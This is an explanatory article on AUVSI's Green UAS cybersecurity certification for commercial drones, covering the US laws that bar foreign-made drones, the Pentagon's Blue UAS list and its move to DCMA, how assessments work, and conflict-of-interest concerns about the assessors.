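# Green UAS: AUVSI's Drone Cybersecurity Certification and the Pentagon's Blue UAS List

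## Why a trade association began certifying drones

Green UAS is a certification programme for commercial drones in the United States. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade association for makers and users of uncrewed vehicles, launched it in February 2023. An uncrewed aircraft system (UAS) is a drone plus its controller, radio links and software. Assessors check the whole system for cybersecurity weaknesses and for parts that US law bars the government from buying. AUVSI modelled the programme on Blue UAS, the Pentagon's list of drones cleared for military purchase. Since July 2025, Green certification has been a recognised route onto that list.

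Trade associations don't usually vet products. AUVSI began doing so because Congress had barred government buyers from purchasing certain drones, and the Pentagon office that vetted the rest served the military and was short of money.

### The security worry

A commercial drone carries a camera, a computer and a radio. Inspecting an electricity substation with one produces images and location records, which may pass through the aircraft's memory, a tablet and the manufacturer's servers. If the servers are in a hostile country, or the software transmits more than the operator knows, the data leaves the operator's control without anyone breaking in. Attackers can also target the radio link. Weak encryption may let them watch the video, and a flaw in the command channel may let them take over the aircraft. Malicious parts are harder to spot because a flight controller or radio module comes with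 its own software, and its maker could hide a function there or add one in a later update.

Congress had much the same risks in mind when it wrote section 1829 of the American Security Drone Act (full text in Rupprecht Law's *American Security Drone Act of 2023*). The section requires a federal purchasing policy covering control over access to the drone, secure and managed software updates, encryption of sensitive data, a ban on sending data to unapproved locations, and a way for users to opt out of transmissions not required by law.

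The worry is mostly about China. Vergun (2020) reported in *DOD Developing Small, Unmanned Aerial System for Warfighters* that when the Pentagon presented its first approved drones in August 2020, it said security and supply-chain concerns about Chinese aircraft had until then kept it from adopting small drones safely. Route Fifty's *Drone cybersecurity assessment program launches* also attributed the concern to Chinese components and software that "could" have been compromised. Neither article cites a case of a drone leaking data to Beijing.

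Congress first regulated drones by country of origin. *Using Country-of-Origin as a Litmus Test for Drone Security Is Bad Policy* (2022), a commentary from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that a federal ban on Chinese drones would do little for security and would deprive agencies of some of the best aircraft on the market. The objection has some force, since an American drone can also have a badly encrypted link.

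### What the two laws forbid

The first ban is section 848 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2020. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets policy for the US military, and this one took effect on 20 December 2019. Section 848 binds the Secretary of Defense, who may not operate a barred drone or sign or renew a contract to buy one. As first enacted, in the version that Wifcon's *Prohibition on Operation or Procurement of Foreign-Made Unmanned Aircraft Systems* preserves, it covered China alone. Congress added Russia, Iran and North Korea in December 2022. The amended text in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* rules out a drone on any of these grounds:

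- a covered country, or a company domiciled in one, is the source of the complete aircraft;
- its flight controller, radio, data transmission device, camera or gimbal (the motorised mount that steadies a camera) comes from such a country or company;
- its ground control system or operating software comes from there;
- it relies on network connectivity or data storage that is located there or that a company domiciled there administers.

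Congress's list covers the parts that steer the drone, capture images, and store or transmit data, but not motors, batteries or propellers. The industry calls a drone that passes all four tests "NDAA-compliant," a term that describes where its components came from. Section 848 doesn't require anyone to try attacking the radio link or to check the software for flaws, so a fully compliant drone can still be easy to hack.

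The 2022 amendment also applies to the Pentagon's contractors. Since 1 October 2024, the department may not sign a contract with a company that uses equipment from a covered drone maker for defence work. The law names the Chinese firm DJI as a covered maker and includes others by category, such as any drone company domiciled in one of the four countries. The ban exempts counter-drone testing and training, as well as intelligence and electronic warfare, and the Secretary can waive it by certifying to Congress that the national interest requires a waiver.

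Civil agencies became subject to a separate ban under the American Security Drone Act, which President Biden signed on 22 December 2023 as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024. Section 848 restricts individual parts of the aircraft, whereas the Act restricts drones according to who manufactured or assembled them. A drone is banned if its maker is a "covered foreign entity", a company on a list that the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, keeps in the government's contractor database. The list covers several categories, including companies domiciled in China or subject to Chinese government influence. The purchasing ban also applies to the communication links and control components that collect and transmit sensitive information, but the Act has no equivalent of section 848's list of cameras and gimbals.

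The Act took effect in stages. The ban on buying barred drones with government purchase cards applied immediately, according to *American Security Drone Act of 2023*, a notice to cardholders from GSA, the government's central purchasing agency. Two more bans followed on 22 December 2025 under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 40*, the purchasing rule that implements the Act. Agencies may no longer hire contractors to fly barred drones, and nobody may spend federal money on buying or operating them. The rule applies to contracts of any value and expires on 22 December 2028.

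The Act has wide exceptions. The departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice may use barred drones for purposes such as research, counterterrorism and criminal investigations, and there are also exceptions for wildfire management, search and rescue, accident investigation and weather science. State and local police and emergency services may still buy any drone with their own money. But a police department that buys drones with a federal grant needs to know who made them, unless it has an approval or waiver. The Act gave thousands of civil buyers a reason to want proof of who made a drone, but it did not create an office to supply that proof.

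### Blue UAS and its bottleneck

The military already had such an office in the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. DIU had spent 18 months helping the Army find a cheap reconnaissance drone that a soldier could carry in a rucksack. That work led to Blue sUAS, where the "s" stands for "small". Seapower's *Defense Unit Certifies Five Small Commercial UAS for Government Use* (2020) described the new drones as the Army design with different controllers and radios to suit users across the federal government, all compliant with section 848. The Pentagon gave $13.4 million to five companies, Altavian, Parrot, Skydio, Teal and Vantage Robotics, to begin production. Mike Brown, DIU's director at the time, explained the purpose: "We need an alternative to Chinese-made small drones".

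DIU began a second round in October 2021, when it signed agreements with 11 vendors to test a new approval process, according to UAS Vision. It also raised the weight limit (from 1.4 kg to 25 kg, according to Janes), which let in larger aircraft for mapping and inspection. Sources that date Blue UAS to 2021 generally refer to this broader programme and its Cleared List of complete drones that any part of the military could buy.

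Blue status included an authority to operate (ATO), which compliance with section 848 did not provide. An ATO is a military official's formal acceptance of the cybersecurity risk of using a system, given after reviewing the evidence and weighing the weaknesses that remain. DIU's *New Industry Cyber Effort To Help Strengthen UAS Industrial Base Launched* (2022) describes this sort of accreditation as "an inherently governmental function", so no outside body could issue it. A military unit needs an ATO to use a drone, but the ATO serves no purpose for a power company.

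It also meant that each new entry took up a lot of official time, and DIU had little to spare. In September 2022, AUVSI (2022) announced that 13 drones were waiting to join the list and that demand had outrun DIU's ability to expand it "due to limited funding and manpower". AUVSI had a rival service to promote, but DIU also reported a funding problem that month. Its acting director, Mike Madsen, said that the Pentagon had no funding for a unified approach to small drones beyond fiscal year 2023 and that the Blue UAS team would move to other problems.

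Besides money, a manufacturer needed a military customer. According to DIU's *AUVSI Launches Green UAS Cybersecurity Certification Program For Commercial Drones* (2023), a defence organisation had to request and pay for a drone's addition to the list outside DIU's own selection rounds. A manufacturer whose drone met every legal requirement therefore had little chance of getting on the list if no military unit was interested. Andrew Schroeder, head of marketing at the Montana drone maker Vision Aerial, told Commercial UAV News that it was "practically impossible" for a commercial manufacturer to become Blue certified. He was promoting his company's bid for Green certification at the time, and he overstated the difficulty, since DIU added 17 drones in December 2022.

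Still, many manufacturers were waiting to get drones on the Blue UAS list. McNabb's *Defense Innovation Unit Expands Blue UAS List with New Platforms and Capabilities* (2025) reported that DIU received 369 proposals for a February 2025 fly-off in the California desert, and that military evaluators picked 23 aircraft to go forward for compliance and security checks. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Exempts Certain Drones and Components from Covered List* (2026) counted a little over 39 drones on the list by January 2026, a month after it moved from DIU to the Defense Contract Management Agency.

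### A military list in civil hands

The Blue UAS list was short, and civil manufacturers complained that they were losing sales because buyers outside the military had come to treat Blue status as a general stamp of approval and passed over compliant drones that lacked it. In February 2022 a group of them petitioned Congress. *NDAA Compliant, US Drone Manufacturers Petition Congress to Remove Blue sUAS Requirement* (McNabb, 2022) reported their request that the General Services Administration (GSA), whose purchasing schedule is a standard catalogue for federal agencies, stop requiring Blue status. According to DroneLife, two of the affected companies, Skyfish and Terraview, had asked DIU to evaluate their aircraft, and DIU told them it lacked the funding and resources.

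DIU replied that nobody had asked civil agencies to use its list this way. In a statement reproduced on the dealer ADS's page *Blue UAS Cleared List*, DIU said that the rules behind Blue UAS apply only to the Department of Defense, and that other agencies could still buy compliant drones from outside the list and do the same administrative checks themselves.

DIU was right about the law. Section 848 applies only to the Secretary of Defense, and the later American Security Drone Act does not mention Blue UAS. But in 2020 the Pentagon had introduced the first Blue drones as secure aircraft for "the entire federal government", available through GSA, and as late as February 2023 DIU's own guidance described Blue approval as the step before a place on the GSA schedule. A purchasing officer could understandably mistake the list for a government-wide standard. The advice to repeat the checks was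 also of little use to a county sheriff with no one on staff who could test a drone's firmware.

### AUVSI steps in

AUVSI describes itself as the world's largest non-profit organisation for uncrewed systems and robotics, with corporate and professional members from more than 60 countries in defence, civil and commercial markets. It is also a lobby group. UAS Magazine's *AUVSI commends the inclusion of ASDA in 2024 NDAA* (2023) records its public support for the American Security Drone Act, and Michael Robbins, who spoke for Green UAS at its launch, was AUVSI's chief advocacy officer. Robbins had earlier suggested that certification might give American companies "an advantage over a Chinese product". AUVSI was proposing to judge drones while representing drone companies, and it had a commercial reason to want many of the drones to pass. This makes it important who carries out the tests and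 how, though it does not make the judgements wrong.

Accounts of the founding often treat three separate events as one. On 23 August 2022 AUVSI and Fortress Information Security, a Florida firm that had helped electric utilities vet their suppliers, began work on voluntary cybersecurity standards for uncrewed vehicles in the air, on the ground and at sea. This work started what AUVSI calls its Trusted Cyber Program. In its announcement, AUVSI (2022) promised a framework within a year and did not mention Green UAS.

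The collaboration with DIU became public on 27 September 2022. AUVSI would run a pilot in which cybersecurity firms assessed drones first, and DIU and other government bodies could then do further vetting if they needed it. AUVSI said the partnership would speed up the supply of drones to the Pentagon, but David Michelson, DIU's programme manager for Blue UAS, said that the pilot was "not being done for the DoD", though the department could benefit from it.

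Green UAS opened on 23 February 2023 as the Trusted Cyber Program's first product. Because launch materials also mention the programme's start in August 2022, some later writers have dated Green UAS six months too early. The University of Tulsa's *UTulsa performing critical reviews of products seeking Green UAS certification* gives the earlier date, even though the university reviews drones for the scheme. AUVSI (2023), which announced a separate Trusted Cyber certificate for all kinds of uncrewed vehicle that May, confirms that Green UAS launched in February 2023.

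The new certificate was for customers who did not immediately need an ATO. The launch release, published by HSToday as *AUVSI Launches Cybersecurity Certification Program for Commercial Drones*, listed federal civil agencies, local police, first responders and state transport departments, along with companies in energy, telecoms, manufacturing, agriculture, logistics and surveying. According to the release, Blue UAS lacked "the funding or mandate" to expand to these buyers.

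AUVSI also advertised Green UAS as a pathway to the Blue list, but DIU warned on launch day that Green certification did not guarantee a place on it. Michelson said he would review AUVSI's certifications when a drone had a military sponsor. A manufacturer could now pay for its own assessment without waiting for a military customer, but it still needed one to sell to the armed forces as a Blue supplier.

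## How a drone is assessed for Green UAS

### From application to listing

A manufacturer can apply to AUVSI for certification of a complete drone or a single component. DH Research, for example, applied with a flight controller and telemetry units. Outside assessors then carry out what Unmanned Airspace lists as a security controls assessment and a vulnerability and penetration test. A control is a safeguard, such as an account that locks after several wrong passwords, and the controls assessment checks whether the manufacturer has each one in place. In the penetration test, the assessors try to break in.

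AUVSI's announcements don't list the documents an applicant has to supply. Judging by what they examine, the assessors need the drone and its controller, a record of who made the parts, and evidence of how the company protects its own computers. Schroeder of Vision Aerial told Commercial UAV News that his company was running internal audits, adjusting its drones, checking its suppliers and introducing new security policies in the hope of being among the first on the list.

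Manufacturers can apparently fix the faults that assessors find and continue with their application. In the University of Tulsa's *AUVSI announces TU partnership, expanding cyber security certification*, Casie Ocaña, AUVSI's director of trusted programmes, referred to "review and remediation processes". The announcements don't specify whether a manufacturer must fix every weakness or only the serious ones, or how many attempts it gets. Green UAS has no equivalent of the military official who grants an ATO, so buyers must decide for themselves whether to accept any remaining weaknesses.

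AUVSI makes the final decision and adds successful products to its Green list. Its announcements don't include a fee or a typical duration, though Ocaña acknowledged that manufacturers can struggle with the time and resources verification takes.

When AUVSI certified four more aircraft in December 2024, it said that certification enrols a drone in continual monitoring of its supply chain (AUVSI, 2024). This is useful because a supplier can change hands, or a manufacturer can switch to a cheaper radio, after the assessors have finished. AUVSI did not mention monitoring anything beyond the supply chain, or promise to repeat the penetration test when the manufacturer updates the drone's software.

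### The four domains

AUVSI sorts its controls into four domains: corporate cyber hygiene, product and device security, supply-chain risk, and remote operations and connectivity. The University of Tulsa, whose Oklahoma Cyber Innovation Institute is one of the assessors, gives an idea of the scale. In an undated article, the institute's director, David Keely, says that his team evaluates 240 security controls on each product. The examples are:

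- protection against viruses and other malware
- regular software updates
- security training for employees
- backups that someone has tested
- strong passwords and multifactor authentication
- limits on who can reach data
- secure firewalls and Wi-Fi
- secure configuration of all devices
- logging and monitoring
- controlled physical access

Most of these would suit any office. Staff training and tested backups protect the manufacturer and affect the aircraft only indirectly, so the figure of 240 is not a count of tests on a drone. Keely also mentions questions about the aircraft itself, such as whether someone could hack the controller or interfere with onboard communications.

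Corporate cyber hygiene covers the company's everyday protection of its networks and data. According to Schroeder, AUVSI added this domain to what Blue UAS required. A manufacturer's security matters to its customers because the company keeps sending them software after the sale. If an engineer leaves and their password still works on the update server, anyone who obtains it could send altered software to every drone in service, even if the aircraft had no flaw when it left the factory. An assessor who checks how the company manages access could find that the engineer's account is still active.

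Product and device security concerns the drone itself, along with its controller and software. AUVSI's announcements say little about individual tests, but a government document from Taiwan gives some idea of what they might involve. Taiwan's digital and transport ministries (2026), in *遙控無人機資安檢測規範*, their rules for testing drone cybersecurity, cite AUVSI's product and device framework as one of the references behind the following checks:

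- The tester enters wrong passwords on the ground control station until it locks.
- A scan of all the station's network ports, the numbered channels through which software communicates, looks for any that the manufacturer didn't declare.
- Another scan searches for malware and for known flaws with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10.
- The tester checks that the drone's firmware has protection against someone substituting a different version.
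- In an optional test, the tester sends a false satellite signal that places the drone more than 100 kilometres away. The drone passes if it keeps its true position, lands, returns home or displays a warning on the controller.

The same rules include a test for the data leaks that worried Congress. The tester records the system's network traffic for at least 24 hours, or for as long as the system can run, and compares the destinations with those the manufacturer declared. A controller that sent flight records to an undeclared server would fail.

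These are Taiwan's tests, and AUVSI's may be stricter. For example, Taiwan will pass a drone with an unencrypted radio link if the manual or packaging explains the risk. A manufacturer can also meet the Taiwanese rules by satisfying the Green UAS requirements instead of taking the ministries' tests. For later models in the same series as a Green-certified drone, the ministries defer to AUVSI's maintenance and testing requirements, so AUVSI evidently has some rules for products that change.

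Scans like these mostly find weaknesses that are already catalogued. A penetration tester can look for new ones, or combine several small flaws to take control. In *助攻無人機產業接軌國際市場 工研院攜手AUVSI推動Green UAS認可評鑑*, the Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) describes penetration testing as authorised security staff trying to get into the system to identify its vulnerabilities.

In the supply-chain domain, assessors look at where components come from and who owns the companies that make them, and they check compliance with section 848. A manufacturer might buy its gimbals from an American company without knowing that a factory in Shenzhen makes them and the American company only adds its label. The invoice would list an American seller, but the drone would still break section 848's rule on gimbals.

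To trace suppliers further back, AUVSI partnered with Altana, a company that maps supply chains with AI. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Enhances Green UAS Program With New Tiers* reported in December 2025 that Altana's platform follows a product through several tiers of suppliers, from raw materials to finished goods. A drone maker usually knows its direct suppliers but may not know where they get their parts, so a questionnaire would miss whatever the manufacturer has missed. Altana's map gives assessors a separate source to check against the manufacturer's account. It can show them that a radio has a Chinese supplier two steps back, but they still need to test the radio to find out whether it does anything it shouldn't.

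The last domain, remote operations and connectivity, covers drones that rely on a network during a mission. A utility might fly an inspection drone from a control room hundreds of kilometres away and send the video through a cloud service. Even if the aircraft were secure, a flaw in the service could let one customer's login open another customer's live feed. AUVSI's announcements describe this domain in less detail than the others. The plan AUVSI announced in 2022 for its pilot with DIU had a similar category called "data link connectivity and encryption".

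### Cleared and Certified

Since December 2025, Green UAS has had two tiers. Green UAS Cleared is a faster review that AUVSI designed to lead directly into the Blue UAS process. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, it focuses on where components come from, foreign ownership and control, and the product's cybersecurity. Green UAS Certified is the full review. It evaluates cybersecurity more extensively, examines how customers will use the drone, and looks more closely at remote operations and connectivity. AUVSI recommends it for connected operations such as emergency response and critical infrastructure inspection.

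AUVSI divided its assessments this way before it named the tiers. HSToday reported at the launch in February 2023 that AUVSI planned to assess remote operations only for drones that were not going on to seek Blue status. A drone intended for the military can therefore get a narrower review from AUVSI than one intended for a fire department. The December announcement doesn't mention penetration testing in its description of either tier, so a buyer relying on such a test should ask whether the assessors did one.

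The word "Cleared" can also mislead readers of older documents, because "Green UAS Cleared List" was the name of the whole list before the tiers existed. AUVSI (2025) used it that way in July 2025 when it added a surveying drone. An aircraft that joined the list in those years may have had the full review, as Ascent AeroSystems' Spirit did according to UAS Vision's *Ascent Aerosystems Spirit Awarded AUVSI Green UAS Certification*. The confusion persists in a guide by the dealer MFE IS, which lists drones from both tiers together and notes only that each may hold either status.

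### The assessors

Fortress, AUVSI's original partner, helped develop the Green UAS standard. In May 2023 AUVSI also named Fortress the "official compliance evaluator" for its wider Trusted Cyber certificate, which uses four very similar frameworks.

In 2024 AUVSI and Fortress brought in the University of Tulsa, Oklahoma State University and Tulsa Innovation Labs, which leads a federally designated technology hub in the city. AUVSI wanted more assessors so that manufacturers could finish sooner and at lower cost. The partners planned to take on a first group of companies by 1 May. According to an undated University of Tulsa article, the university had completed five reviews and had three more under way. Both students and academic staff work on the reviews.

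Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) is the first assessor outside the United States. It announced its authorisation on 4 June 2026. AUVSI and ITRI had signed an agreement in Washington that January on cybersecurity testing, which expanded penetration testing in Taiwan. Taiwanese manufacturers can now have their drones evaluated in Taiwan, and ITRI's chairman, Wu Tsung-tsong, expects this to help them reach foreign markets faster.

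The requirements stay the same. McNabb (2026), in *Taiwan's Green UAS Milestone Highlights a Potential Path*, stresses that the arrangement does not bypass American security rules. She suggests that AUVSI could repeat it in other allied countries, which would help American buyers while domestic factories expand. As of June 2026, it was uncertain whether Europe, Japan or South Korea would get a similar arrangement.

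### The conflict-of-interest question

AUVSI's president, Robbins, told a congressional subcommittee that its members create uncrewed systems, so some applicants for Green certification may be paying members. Applicants also bear the costs of going through certification. AUVSI developed the risk model behind its Trusted Cyber certificate with a working group that included companies of all sizes and government agencies.

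The trade press was suspicious early on. Mortimer (2023), in *AUVSI launch green UAS scheme for America*, wrote that AUVSI had traditionally served defence vendors ahead of small companies, and predicted that the scheme would "muddy the waters further". That September, *Commercial UAV Expo visit* (2023), a column in sUAS News, called anything AUVSI started "dubious until proven otherwise" and accused it of looking "to soak the membership first". Neither piece names a drone that passed when it should have failed. If AUVSI mainly wants its members' money, it might charge too much for a sound review. The worry for a buyer is that AUVSI might be reluctant to fail a company whose support it needs.

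Using outside assessors partly addresses this. A university laboratory doesn't lobby for drone makers, and it would damage its reputation by overlooking an obvious flaw. AUVSI also has a reason to be strict. The Pentagon has accepted it as a Recognized Assessor for the Blue list, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *AUVSI Announced as a Blue UAS Recognized Assessor*, and it could lose that position if it issued a run of bad certificates.

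AUVSI authorises the assessors and makes the final decision, and the assessors have interests of their own. Fortress helped write the standard and has promoted it to buyers. In Fortress Information Security's *Develops Standardized Means of Evaluating Cybersecurity for Drones*, the company's vice president Tobias Whitney called Green UAS a "game changer" that would make cybersecurity a critical criterion in purchasing.

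The arrangement in Taiwan raises a similar difficulty, because ITRI's first applicant was also its testing partner. On the day ITRI announced its authorisation, it signed an agreement to work on Green UAS testing with the Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation (AIDC), a manufacturer that the Taipei Times' *ITRI obtains Green UAS certification for drones* (2026) describes as state-backed. Jiang (2026), in *AIDC First to Apply for Green UAS Certification*, reported that AIDC was also the first company to submit a drone.

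Certification bodies can manage such conflicts with rules, for instance by barring assessors from reviewing a business partner's product or by letting rejected applicants appeal to someone independent. AUVSI mentions neither kind of rule in its announcements of the programme and its partnerships, and it says little there about how often it rejects products. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Announces Green UAS Certification for Hoverfly Spectre Tethered Drone*, AUVSI said when it certified the Spectre that more than a dozen other companies were at some stage of review. It did not say how many had failed or given up, so outsiders can't tell how hard the assessment is to pass.

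## How Green status leads to the Blue list

When Green UAS opened in February 2023, certification didn't entitle a drone to a place on the Blue list. In July 2025 DIU promised to list every drone that completed Green certification. DCMA took over the list that December, and its published account of how drones get on the list doesn't mention Green UAS, so a manufacturer can no longer be sure that a Green certificate is enough.

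### From no guarantee to automatic listing

At first, as Mortimer reported, a Green drone still needed a military sponsor to move to the Blue list. The link between the two began to change in April 2024, starting with parts, when AUVSI and DIU signed a memorandum of understanding that let companies with Green certification share their data directly with DIU. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Cybersecurity enhancement the aim of AUVSI & DIU pact* (2024), the aim was to get certified components onto the Blue UAS Framework, the list of compliant components and software. A radio maker could give DIU the evidence it had already assembled for AUVSI, and drone makers stood to gain a wider choice of parts that DIU had already checked. But DIU did not commit to accepting any component, and the memorandum did little for a company that had certified a complete drone.

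DIU turned to complete drones in 2025. UAS Vision's *DIU Announces Two-Tiered System for Blue UAS* describes a plan from before June of that year. Manufacturers would pay for their own compliance assessments, and DIU would use Green UAS to establish compliance for the Cleared List.

The White House and the Pentagon's leadership then pressed DIU to move fast. On 6 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14307, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", which gave DIU 90 days to expand the Blue list. On 10 July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to approve "hundreds of American products" for the military to buy, in the Department of Defense memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). At the time the list held 33 drones, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *White House and DoD Unleash New Directives on Drones*.

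DIU recognised AUVSI's Green certification as an authorised pathway to Blue UAS Cleared status in an announcement reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *DIU Outlines Immediate Updates to Blue UAS Lists*. DIU said that drones that had completed the Green process "will be added" to the Cleared List, effective immediately. They needed no military sponsor or second assessment. AUVSI's 16 July release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy, described the drones as already Blue UAS Cleared and eligible for military purchase.

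DIU now accepted Green certification as sufficient for the Blue list, though two years earlier it had not guaranteed a place there. Neither organisation reported making the Green assessment stricter before this decision. The government's need for a longer list explains the change better than any new evidence about the drones.

Hegseth's memo also opened two other routes to the Blue list. It allowed the first general or admiral in a unit's chain of command to certify American-made drones after testing, using a checklist from DIU. For drones from permitted foreign countries, and for unfamiliar American ones with complex supply chains, it let several bodies, including the military departments and Special Operations Command, certify independently and required them to answer submissions within 14 days. A manufacturer whose drone interests a general may therefore not need a Green certificate, which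 is most useful to companies with no one in the military to vouch for their drones.

### Cleared, Select and Framework

The Blue list has three parts, which Bennet (2026), in *DCMA Official Highlights Expedited Blue List Onboarding for Unmanned Systems Vendors*, describes as follows:

- The Blue UAS Cleared List contains complete drones that the government may buy and operate.
- Blue UAS Select contains drones that came in through a competition or a military partner and hold an authority to operate.
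- The Blue UAS Framework contains compliant components and software for companies that build small drones.

Green certification leads to the Cleared List, but a military official still has to decide whether to grant a listed drone an authority to operate. Under DIU's 2025 plan, the assessors' reports on Cleared drones would give the armed services data they could use in that decision. Select drones already have an authority to operate, which typically lasts 24 months. To keep it longer, a drone has to pass a new evaluation sponsored by one of the services or win another competition.

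Official documents conflict on whether a Cleared drone comes with an authority to operate (ATO). Hegseth's memo states that items on the Blue List "have ATOs" and makes no exception for Cleared drones. *Blue UAS Cleared List* (2026), a buyer's guide from the trade site DroneXL, makes the same claim. But after the memo, DIU updated its website to separate Cleared from Select, and it mentioned an ATO only for Select. DIU's definitions are newer and more specific, so a buyer should not assume that a Cleared drone has an ATO.

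The memo made an authority to operate easier to get. Commanders at the rank of colonel or Navy captain may now grant one for any small drone that complies with the law, if it stays off the department's networks. A unit that buys a Cleared drone may need only its own commander's approval to fly it.

Some people on military bases already treat the list as permission to fly. In *Blue List makes waves in the Pacific* (Kaneshiro, 2026), Major Eric Scholl of DCMA recalls asking the office that controls a training range in Hawaii how it approves flights. The office answered, "if it's on the Blue List, I let them fly it", and a drone that wasn't on the list stayed on the ground. Scholl doesn't mention a separate check for an authority to operate.

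A place on the list can also be temporary. DroneXL reported that in one week in March 2025, eight companies came off the list and three joined, which cut the number of vendors from 15 to 10. It attributes the removals to a periodic refresh and found no security fault behind them. One of the removed aircraft, Ascent AeroSystems' Spirit, was back on the list by September.

Listing applies to one configuration of one model, so a drone with a different radio or different firmware is unlisted until someone reassesses it. This is a problem because drones need regular software updates. DIU responded by scanning new code automatically, which it said could get an update to users in 24 to 96 hours, compared with 12 to 18 months in a traditional military programme.

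### AUVSI's second job

In the same July announcement, DIU named AUVSI as one of its first three Recognized Assessors, along with the companies MTSI and Dark Wolf Solutions. A Recognized Assessor examines drones and components for the Blue list and reports its findings to the government. DIU had asked for applicants on 2 June, according to *Pentagon Transfers Blue sUAS Program to DCMA* (McNabb, 2025). In September it announced three more assessors, Edgesource, Legion X and SpiderOak, bringing the total to six, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Assessors Selected To Help DIU Speed Inclusion On Blue UAS List*.

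The manufacturer pays for the evaluation. After it submits a proposal, the assessors estimate the evaluation's cost and duration, and the manufacturer picks an assessor, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Creates Recognized Assessors Group to Evaluate Drones for Military Use*. DIU hoped that competition between assessors would lower prices.

Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors*, an account of a DIU webinar, describes the work DIU wanted for the money. Assessors look into who owns and controls the company, and they take the drone apart to trace its critical electronics because a parts list may be wrong or incomplete. They also run penetration tests and check the drone against federal cybersecurity standards. Few organisations can do all of this alone, so DIU encouraged applicants to form teams. SpiderOak, for example, brought in Ridgeline International for hardware penetration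 testing and reverse engineering, according to ExecutiveBiz.

AUVSI therefore has two roles related to the Blue list. As the owner of Green UAS, it sets the requirements, decides which products pass and publishes its own list. As a Recognized Assessor, it applies the government's criteria and submits a report, and the government decides whether to list the drone. A company interested only in military sales could hire AUVSI or Dark Wolf for a Blue assessment without ever holding a Green certificate. AUVSI advertised both services in July 2025, but the direct Blue assessment had to wait until DIU finished a standard framework for assessors.

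DIU told prospective assessors that it would review each report and make the final decision itself. But it promised to add every drone that completed Green certification to the Pentagon's Blue list, which would in effect let AUVSI, a trade association, decide whether to list those drones.

DIU also required assessors to avoid relationships or financial interests that might bias their work. DIU chose AUVSI, which represents drone manufacturers, but DIU's announcement doesn't explain how AUVSI met this condition. According to AUVSI's release, the assessor role also allows it to take part in developing updated assessment criteria, so it may help write the rules it applies to companies in its own industry.

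The commercial assessors also have a conflict of interest, because manufacturers choose which one to hire and have no reason to prefer the strictest. McNabb warned that standards would be harder to keep consistent with several companies testing drones. DIU planned to give them all the same playbook and reporting criteria. Hegseth's memo adds another check by making the list a "trust-but-verify system", in which DCMA samples products to see whether they meet the legal requirements. Sampling could catch an assessor that regularly overlooks Chinese parts, but only if DCMA inspects enough drones.

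### The move to DCMA

Hegseth ordered DIU to hand the list to DCMA, whose staff oversee defence contracts and work inside manufacturers' plants. Robbins, AUVSI's president, welcomed the decision. He told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon shifts control of Blue UAS List to DCMA*, 2025) that the list had always been an "unfunded mandate" for DIU and that DCMA had more people and money. He doubted the change would speed up drone purchases without a bigger budget for them.

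The handover took place on 3 December 2025, about a month before the deadline. According to DIU (2025), it had by then added 81 companies to the list, which on 19 November offered over 39 drone systems and 165 components. Companies probably outnumbered drones because many make only parts. DroneXL counts more than 50 aircraft by early 2026, while Morgan Lewis gives a little over 39 that January. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the two sources counted variants of the same drone differently.

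A new DCMA unit called Unmanned Systems–Experimental, in Palmdale, California, now runs the list under Air Force Colonel Dustin Thomas. DIU still advises on standards and updates the checklists. DCMA wants the website to become a marketplace where the armed forces can buy drones by the end of 2027, according to *US-X launches Blue List UAS website* (Gauvin, 2025).

Kaneshiro (2026), in *DCMA accelerates Blue List process*, described the procedure in July 2026:

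1. The manufacturer submits a packet, based on the checklist, through DCMA's Blue List portal.
2. It hires a Recognized Assessor to evaluate the company and its drone or components.
3. The assessor submits a report through the portal.
4. On the basis of that report, DCMA may add the manufacturer to the list.

Kaneshiro calls this "one way" to join the Blue list, and military units can still sponsor an assessment. His example is a company that submitted its first packet in September 2025 and was among the first to use an outside assessor under DCMA. Its programme manager, Paul Ginsburg, said the company had been unsure whether a few components complied, and that the assessor and DCMA cleared this up within days.

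Thomas named four security checks in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Blue UAS Shift*. One covers foreign ownership, control and influence, meaning who owns the company or could direct it from abroad. The others are basic cyber compliance, an analysis of the supply chain, and a physical teardown "to confirm what's actually inside". If the assessors find a barred part, they and the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) help the manufacturer look for a replacement.

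DCMA also wants to avoid examining the same parts repeatedly. Perry (2025), in *DCMA champions ‘Drone Dominance’ objectives*, describes a method the agency tested that September. A military unit sponsors a drone and delivers it for inspection, and DCMA compares every component with the Blue list. If DCMA has already approved them all, the drone goes on the list. If one is new, an assessor examines only that component, or the manufacturer swaps it for an approved one. Thomas said that a full assessment costs more than $80,000, while reviewing one component costs $5,000 to $20,000. Once a component is on the list, other manufacturers can use it without paying for another review.

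Titan Dynamics, which makes 3D-printed drones, took part in the trial. DCMA found a few non-compliant components in its parts list, and the company redesigned, rebuilt and resubmitted the drone the same day. Its chief technology officer, Noah Benton, said the whole process took 10 days from the first email to listing. The company had three advantages that others may lack: a military sponsor, a design it could change within a day, and close attention from DCMA, which called the case its "first real test".

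Checking parts one at a time can miss security flaws in how a manufacturer connects them. A drone could have an approved flight controller and an approved radio and still accept commands over an unencrypted link. The cyber compliance check would have to catch that, but Thomas did not specify whether it includes the penetration testing that DIU had asked of assessors. A Green review that includes penetration testing could therefore give a military buyer information that a list of approved components does not.

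### Whether a Green certificate is still enough

Neither DCMA nor AUVSI has published anything that settles whether a new Green certificate still puts a drone on the Blue list automatically. DIU's July 2025 promise had no end date, and neither organisation has announced its withdrawal. But DCMA describes no separate route for Green drones in its procedure, and says only that a listing "may" follow a favourable assessor's report.

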